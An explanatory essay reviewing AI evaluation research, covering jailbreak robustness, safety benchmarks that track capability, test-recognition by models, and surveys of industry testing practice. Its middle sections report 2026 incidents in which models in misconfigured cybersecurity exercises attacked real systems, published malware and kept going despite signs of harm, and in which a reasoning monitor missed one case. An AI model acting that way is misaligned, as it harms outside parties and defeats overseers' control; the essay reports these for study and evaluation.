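- **Preventing jailbreaks may be easier than protecting a classifier.** A classifier has to give the right label for every image, but a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can break a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.
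- **Several layers of safeguards may be enough.** They accept that filters and monitoring protect users, but complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.
- **Newer models are harder to attack.** They think this is generally true, but most models still fail against a determined attacker.

The last two objections make the paper's title seem too strong. A company that makes successful attacks rarer has made progress, just as locking out suspicious users helps protect an image classifier. The paper argues more convincingly that nobody can measure how well a model would withstand the strongest attacks, which matters most if a single successful attack could do great damage.

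Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether they want to expose a real danger or understand attacks scientifically. For scientific study, they favour small, exactly defined problems. Models that can take actions may provide some of these. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. If the attacker tells the model to send an email, a tester can check whether it did. The remaining difficulty is the work of building a realistic setting, with working tools and believable documents.

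### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

TrustLLM found that useful models tend to be more trustworthy. One possible explanation is that some tests of trustworthiness largely measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined this possibility for safety benchmarks. Its title refers to presenting an ordinary gain in capability as an advance in safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

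They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. With n models and no ties, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and opposite ones give −100%.

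For all the benchmarks below, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite a jailbreak | −31.4% |
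| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology questions | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so this measure barely distinguishes ETHICS and TruthfulQA from them.

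How researchers score a property can matter as much as the property itself. For calibration on a set of exam questions, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 20.1%. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can be useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, but across models it mostly shows which model is more accurate.

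#### What a high correlation means

A correlation doesn't show that capability caused the better safety score. Companies that can afford to train larger models may also do more safety training. But Ren and colleagues still found a correlation of 69.7% for TruthfulQA among base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. So safety training probably can't account for most of the correlation.

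The exact correlations are uncertain because the sample had only 26 models. At that size, a measured correlation of 40%, the researchers' upper limit for "low", is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0% to 70%. The correlations can also change as models do. ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, may once have measured something separate from ordinary accuracy, but by 2024 its correlation with accuracy was 97.9%.

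A more basic objection is that a property can matter for safety even if it improves with capability. A patient who asks about the dose of a medicine is safer with a model that gives the correct dose, whatever made it more accurate. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve some safety properties. They argue that safety researchers should work on problems that making models larger won't solve, and that companies shouldn't present the results of making a model larger as safety work. This seems right, but a hospital choosing between two models should still prefer the one that gives fewer false answers.

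The researchers also stress that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero. The weapons benchmark has a strongly negative correlation, because more capable models usually knew more about biological weapons and so scored worse. A company therefore can't improve that score just by training a larger model.

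### Current advice on testing

In *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on a particular set of tests. The company uses such tests to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. It defines a safety evaluation as a test of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, not of specific capabilities. The request used in a test may be harmless, such as a question about the right dose of a drug.

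Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers who study AI's effects on users' wellbeing to state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, and to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. If a test counted only harmful answers, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

Governments have also agreed on some common advice through NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose original name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members include the European Union, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul.

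NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses construct validity near the start. It advises testers to define what they want to measure, explain why the chosen tasks measure it, and list what the tasks leave out. It also warns that automatic scoring can lead testers to measure what is easy for a machine to score.

The guidance also applies the idea of a held-out test to the tester's own choices. A tester may need to try several prompts and settings to find out what a model can do, but one who tuned the prompts on the final questions would overestimate the model's ability. The guidance suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final result.

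#### Checking the judge

NAAIMES advises testers to compare a model judge's decisions with those of people on a representative sample. One technique it mentions, prediction-powered inference, uses the comparison to correct the result. In its simplest form,

estimated rate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample).

Suppose an automated judge marks 12% of 5,000 answers as harmful. People check a random 200 of them and find 18 harmful (9%), while the judge marked 26 of those 200 (13%). The judge overstated the rate by 4 percentage points in this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 5,000 is 8%. If the judge wrongly marked nine of the 200 as harmful and missed one that was, the margin of error is about 3.2 points. With the human labels alone, it would be about 4 points. The judge therefore adds some precision despite its bias, but only because people have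 measured that bias.

The correction can't help if the people are also wrong. For dangerous technical instructions, testers might need specialists, who are expensive and may disagree.

The guidance deals mainly with capability tests, so it doesn't cover much of what researchers in this area want to know. It leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, of deliberate attacks on safeguards, and of models that carry out long tasks with tools. By Anthropic's definition, most safety evaluations therefore fall outside the guidance. The network plans to give more attention to models that take actions.

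### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 80% of test cases and always behaves well in those, but does something harmful in 5% of the others. It will fail 1% of all the test cases. If real users' requests never look like a test, it will fail on 5% of them. Adding more test cases of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to 5%.

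Testers can look for places where a model writes that it suspects a test, and NAAIMES asks them to report these. But a model may recognise a test without writing about it, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure how often this happens. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) listed among its limitations that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

A model may also mistake a real situation for a test. In 2026, several models caused harm while saying that their surroundings were simulated.

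### Tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents, which it reported on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It later found a fourth.

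In September Anthropic published a longer assessment of the four incidents. All had happened in exercises from the same outside partner. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did because someone had misconfigured the environment. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

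Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems.

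The designers wanted these exercises to measure hacking skill. They assumed the environment was sealed, so they removed the usual safeguards and let a model attack whatever it found. When that assumption proved wrong, the exercises became unplanned tests of how models behave when they can do real damage.

#### Did the models think it was a simulation?

Anthropic's first report said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. The models had written this in their reasoning. The company now says it shouldn't have made such a strong claim about the models' beliefs on that evidence alone.

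Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown individual pieces of evidence without the earlier history, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

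Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. The experiments support this better than the first explanation, that the model attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation. If that were the reason, the model should have become more careful as evidence against the simulation grew. But Anthropic was assessing its own product. It has given METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, wide access to the records and staff for a separate investigation.

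The incidents also exposed a weakness in automatic monitoring. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact. These monitors caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one, which they missed because they relied on the model's reasoning that the target was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but it would leave some questions about the models open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

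#### Repeating the mistake on purpose

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this serious. None of its cybersecurity exercises had combined a task impossible to complete within the rules with mixed signs about whether the setting was real or simulated. Anthropic has since built such an exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

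The improvement may be real, but the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The exercise can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet, where Mythos 5 had also said its surroundings were simulated.

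## How researchers and companies test: reviews of papers and surveys

Anthropic could model its new exercise on failures it had already seen. Most researchers have no such record and largely test their models the way others in their field do. Several groups have studied these habits by reading samples of published papers, and others have asked people in companies how they test.

### What 200 papers reported

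For *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022), Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues sampled 200 papers from three leading conferences: 100 from ACL, on language processing (2017–2021), 75 from CVPR, on computer vision (2019–2021), and 25 from MICCAI, on medical imaging (2021). The five researchers, all at Google, divided the papers by subject and agreed on a set of labels through repeated discussion. Of the 200 papers, 195 evaluated at least one model.

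| | ACL | CVPR | MICCAI | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with an evaluation | 97 | 73 | 25 | 195 |
| Used i.i.d. test data | 78 | 72 | 25 | 175 |
| Used other test data | 28 | 21 | 4 | 53 |
| Reported statistical significance | 24 | 0 | 7 | 31 |
| Reported error bars | 10 | 6 | 10 | 26 |

Some papers used both kinds of test data, but 142 of the 195 (73%) used only i.i.d. data. Probably not all of the other 53 tested a distribution shift. Some did, for example by training a model on texts about earthquakes and testing it on texts about floods. But the researchers also counted reference translations and hand-compiled word lists as "other" data, and a paper can use those without testing a model under different conditions.

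The medical papers reported error bars much more often than the rest (40% against 9%), but only four of the 25 used other test data. An error bar calculated from one hospital's images shows how precise the estimate is for that hospital, but doesn't show whether accuracy would drop at another. Because the sample is small, the true share of medical papers that used other test data could be from about 6% to 35%.

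The most popular metrics were accuracy and a family that includes F1, which can be written as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Suppose 100 pedestrians appear in a test. One detector misses 10 of them and raises 35 false alarms, and another misses 20 and raises 20 false alarms. Both have an F1 of 0.8, although the second misses twice as many people.

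Hutchinson and colleagues found no fairness analyses in the sample, and few papers that gave separate results for different groups or conditions.

### Testing a method and testing a product

Hutchinson and colleagues don't think i.i.d. tests are a mistake in themselves. They point out that whether something is good depends on its use. For example, a good glass for a toddler is different from a good glass for serving wine to the boss.

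A learner-centric evaluation judges a learning method. For example, a researcher might train two networks on the same images and test both on a random sample from the same collection, so an unfamiliar camera can't explain a difference in their scores. An application-centric evaluation is meant to predict what will happen when people use a particular model with the staff, equipment and other software around it.

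The problem arises when someone treats the result of a learner-centric evaluation as evidence that a product is fit for use. Hutchinson and colleagues identify six assumptions people make when they replace the question "is this model fit for use?" with "what is its accuracy?". Their example is an app that identifies groceries for blind people, but the assumptions apply equally to the pedestrian detector in a self-driving car. Below, X is the camera image, Y the correct label and Ŷ the detector's label.

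| Assumption | What the tester still has to judge | What the test now leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Only direct consequences matter | The benefit and harm the detector causes | Whether the people filmed for the training data agreed to it, and whether residents accept the cars |
| Data capture everything relevant about the setting | The benefit and harm, given Ŷ, X and Y | The brakes, the planning software and the person behind the wheel |
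| The image doesn't matter once the detector has labelled it | The benefit and harm, given Ŷ and Y | Whether a missed pedestrian was on the pavement or crossing the road |
| Benefit and harm are numbers that testers can average over people | The average benefit or harm per prediction | Whether faster journeys for many people can make up for one death |
| All errors are equally bad | The probability that Ŷ = Y | The difference between missing a person and braking for a shadow |
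| The test images represent future use | The share of correct labels on the test images | Nights, snow and streets in another city |

Uber's crash in Tempe shows how much testers can miss when they make the second assumption. The software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and delayed braking for a second, and the operator was looking at her phone. A test that only compares the detector's labels with the correct ones would not have revealed any of this.

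Ignoring the image can also lead a company to choose the wrong detector. Suppose a test contains 9,000 pedestrians on the pavement and 1,000 crossing the road. Detector A misses 1% of those on the pavement and 10% of those crossing, or 190 people. Detector B misses 3% of those on the pavement and 1% of those crossing, or 280 people. Detector A finds more pedestrians overall (98.1% against 97.2%) but misses ten times as many of those crossing.

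Better tests usually drop one or two of the assumptions and keep the others. Many robustness tests change the images but still count every error equally. Some fairness tests separate people into groups and distinguish kinds of error, but still assume that the test data resemble future use. Hutchinson and colleagues accept that testers can't always avoid these assumptions, and ask them to state the ones they make. They also recommend reporting results at several thresholds instead of a single AUROC, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a system in a car or clinic must use a particular one.

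### Faults that recur across fields

In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues looked for patterns in 107 papers that had re-examined evaluations in areas from translation to recommender systems. They distinguished internal validity (whether a comparison on one benchmark is sound) from external validity (whether progress on that benchmark carries over to other data and tasks).

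Weak baselines were a common internal problem. In information retrieval, the study of search, a non-neural method from 2004 beat every neural method up to 2019. Small technical choices also affected results. In translation, settings that papers often leave out can change the standard score by 1.8 points, while the two best systems on one dataset were only 0.14 points apart. Some test sets also overlapped with the training data. In CIFAR-100, about 10% of the test images have duplicates among the training images.

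One example of the external problems is an X-ray program that appeared to detect collapsed lungs accurately but was largely recognising chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20% on the patients who mattered most clinically.

Overfitting to reused test sets was a small problem on ImageNet and elsewhere, including in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle.

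Liao and colleagues also randomly selected 140 papers published between 2016 and 2021 at four large conferences and counted the datasets and metrics in the 103 that used benchmarks. These papers used an average of 4.1 datasets and 2.2 metrics, and about two-thirds used three datasets or fewer. Even papers that use many datasets may not test how a model handles distribution shift, because researchers often train and test a separate model on each dataset.

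A more recent review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), covers criticism of benchmarks from many disciplines. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, who work for the European Commission's research service, analysed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They started with a well-known critique that Inioluwa Deborah Raji co-wrote, followed its references and the papers that cited it, and repeated this for each relevant paper they found. They sorted the complaints into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial pressure and cheating.

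The researchers searched for critics and started from one, so their collection shows which complaints are common but not what share of benchmarks deserve them. Raji also helped write the review by Liao and colleagues, so the two collections may overlap. Some studies in the newer review do give counts. One examined 24 leading language-model benchmarks and found that only four came with scripts for reproducing the results. Another compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they needed from AI and found no benchmarks for the tasks they most urgently wanted help with.

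### 445 benchmarks for language models

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, studied benchmarks themselves rather than complaints about them. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, screened these and kept 522. Twenty-nine specialists then reviewed the remaining papers, kept 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

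| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Give evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compare the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning, so two tests of it may measure different things.

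The choice of questions was another weakness. Designers used only easily obtained data in 12.3% of benchmarks and some in another 27.0%. Such data can have quirks that are easy to miss. For example, the AIME mathematics contest bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on AIME is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers.

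The percentages are less exact than they look. Two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 papers, and their average kappa was 0.52. This version of kappa assumes that a guesser is equally likely to pick any option, so on a question with three options, 0.52 would mean the reviewers agreed about 68% of the time. They probably found it easier to agree on whether a paper used a statistical test than on whether a definition was contested.

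The share that dealt with uncertainty was 16.0%. In the earlier study of 200 papers, 31 of 195 (16%) reported significance, and others reported only error bars. These figures show no sign of improvement, but they can't establish a trend because the two studies covered different kinds of paper.

Psychologists have long checked construct validity by comparing tests with one another. Scores on a test of honesty should agree with scores on other tests of honesty (convergent validity) and shouldn't simply follow scores on a test of something else, such as general knowledge (discriminant validity). Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, which is a warning sign of poor discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

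Many of these concerns are old. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024, mostly about language processing. Language models labelled the papers, and the researchers checked every label by hand. They identified 22 recurring concerns and found that institutional checklists for researchers leave out many of them. Researchers were already writing about unclear evaluation goals in 1981, so the field has had decades to act on this literature, though newcomers may not know it.

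### What influential papers claim to value

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined how researchers justify their work in the 100 most cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the qualities each sentence presented as desirable.

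Performance appeared in 96 of the 100 papers, generalisation in 89, quantitative evidence in 85, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. Sixty-eight papers didn't mention any societal need, and only four carefully explained how the work would meet one. One paper discussed possible harms and another briefly mentioned them.

Pairs of researchers independently labelled 40% of the papers. They agreed only moderately on which values each paper contained (kappa 0.45), but better on whether it discussed harms (0.79). The gap between 96 papers and two is far too large for such disagreements to explain.

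The sample has other limits. Highly cited papers are not typical, and someone who proposes a general method for training networks may have little to say about any particular harm. Half of the papers are from 2008 and 2009, before deep networks were in wide use, and all appeared before 2020, when ICML listed trustworthy machine learning as a topic. The study is good evidence of what leading researchers thought would impress their colleagues in those years, but not of what they would write now.

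### What people in companies report

Published papers don't show how companies test their products, so other researchers have asked the people who build them. Most of these studies are about security.

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations about attacks on machine-learning models. At each organisation they spoke to a developer and someone responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. The interviewers, who worked at Microsoft, don't explain how they chose the organisations. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, ten were cybersecurity firms, and none were startups.

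Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their models. Only five of the 28 had working knowledge of the subject. When the interviewers asked which attack would hurt most, ten chose corrupted training data and only two chose adversarial examples, which researchers have studied heavily. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people chose corrupted data because they remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages. They note that none of the organisations made physical products such as cars or drones, so the answers may not apply to the makers of self-driving cars.

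For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues collected 139 responses to an anonymous, unpaid questionnaire. They first approached people they knew, then directly messaged members of online communities for machine learning practitioners. The participants worked in at least 26 countries, most often in healthcare or IT security. Some had seen attacks that altered a model's inputs or corrupted its training data, but they seemed more worried about ordinary security problems, such as controlling who has access to a system.

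These results probably overstate how much practitioners know about such attacks. One of the online communities was for users of a toolkit for testing adversarial robustness, and some people declined to take part because they felt they didn't know enough. Even so, only 28.7% of participants said they were knowledgeable about attacks on machine learning. Those who knew more were more worried, so some participants may have been unconcerned partly because they knew little about the attacks. But many who dismissed an attack had a good reason, such as that their product gave attackers no opportunity to carry it out.

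In *Practices for Engineering Trustworthy Machine Learning Applications* (2021), Serban, van der Blom and colleagues asked about a wider range of practices. They compiled 14 practices, including checks for bias, risk assessments and outside audits, from research papers and policy documents. They then ran a global survey for three months, but don't describe how they found the participants. Of the 103 people who replied, they kept the 42 who worked in a team that used machine learning and had answered at least half of the questions.

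Most practices were uncommon, and security measures were the least common. Few teams had done risk assessments or arranged audits. More had a statement of values or a way to explain decisions to users. Serban and colleagues suggest that laws giving people a right to an explanation may have encouraged teams to provide explanations. With 42 participants, the margin of error on any percentage is up to about 15 points, and people may exaggerate how careful their own team is.

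None of these surveys can show how often companies test their models under ordinary changes, such as a new camera. Kumar and colleagues deliberately left out failures that didn't involve an attacker, and the list of 14 practices includes robustness only as part of security. Public records on medical devices are more informative. They show that many companies had tested their devices with data from only one or two hospitals.

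The surveys are also old; all the answers predate ChatGPT's release. More recent work still reports low awareness, but it relies partly on the same studies. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of university training and notes that research results often don't reach practitioners. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), which includes new industry interviews, cites an earlier study that concluded awareness was low because companies put functionality first.

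### Why the gap persists

#### Novelty and leaderboards

Researchers may run narrow tests because their careers depend on new methods and record scores. Hutchinson and colleagues found very few papers whose only contribution was a better dataset for an existing task, and they suspect that reviewers favour new models, tasks and metrics. The high counts for performance and novelty in influential papers fit this explanation. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues argue in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (2024) that the pressure to report record scores also leads to bad practices short of fraud.

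This evidence is indirect, because none of these studies asked authors why they chose their tests. Research on adversarial defences provides evidence closer to an experiment. Between 2017 and 2020, as other researchers publicly broke many defences, adaptive attacks went from rare to standard in papers on defences. This suggests that researchers change how they test once their colleagues expect them to.

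#### The cost of realistic data

An adaptive attack takes effort but no new data, whereas testing a skin classifier at another clinic requires access to patient records, permission to use them, and doctors to label the images. Liao and colleagues point out that the cost of collecting and labelling data also makes faults in an existing benchmark hard to correct. Cost is therefore a good explanation for why few tests use realistic conditions, especially in medicine.

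Most papers in the sample of 200 had no error bars of any kind, and cost doesn't explain why. Retraining a network to show how much its results vary can be expensive, but the margin of error for a classifier's accuracy on a held-out test takes one line of arithmetic. Cost is also a weaker excuse than it once was for not testing on realistic shifts, because researchers can download public datasets that include them, such as those in WILDS.

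#### A division of labour

Researchers could also reply that their job is to test methods and that engineers should test products. This is a good argument, because nobody can test a new training method in every hospital that might use it, and an i.i.d. comparison is a sensible way to find out whether the method is worth pursuing.

Testing for research and testing for products also require different practices. Researchers keep test data hidden from whoever builds the model, whereas software engineers usually write their own tests and study every failure. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend something closer to the engineers' approach for products, because a company that suffers when its product fails has less reason to cheat on its own tests.

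But the arrangement works only if engineers do their part, and the surveys suggest that many were relying on someone else. Kumar and colleagues found that security analysts often assumed popular machine learning software was already protected against attacks. One organisation that bought machine learning as a service expected its supplier to handle robustness. In *Ares*, Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022) put part of the blame on researchers, who often assume an attacker with complete knowledge of the network. In practice, only an insider would know that much, and companies worry mainly about outsiders.

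The division of labour is also no defence for a paper that claims to solve a practical problem. Jaeger and colleagues reviewed papers on confidence scores whose stated aim was to help users detect wrong predictions, but many of them tested something else. Similarly, designers who present a benchmark as a measure of harmlessness are making a claim about how a model will behave in use, so they need to provide evidence for it themselves.
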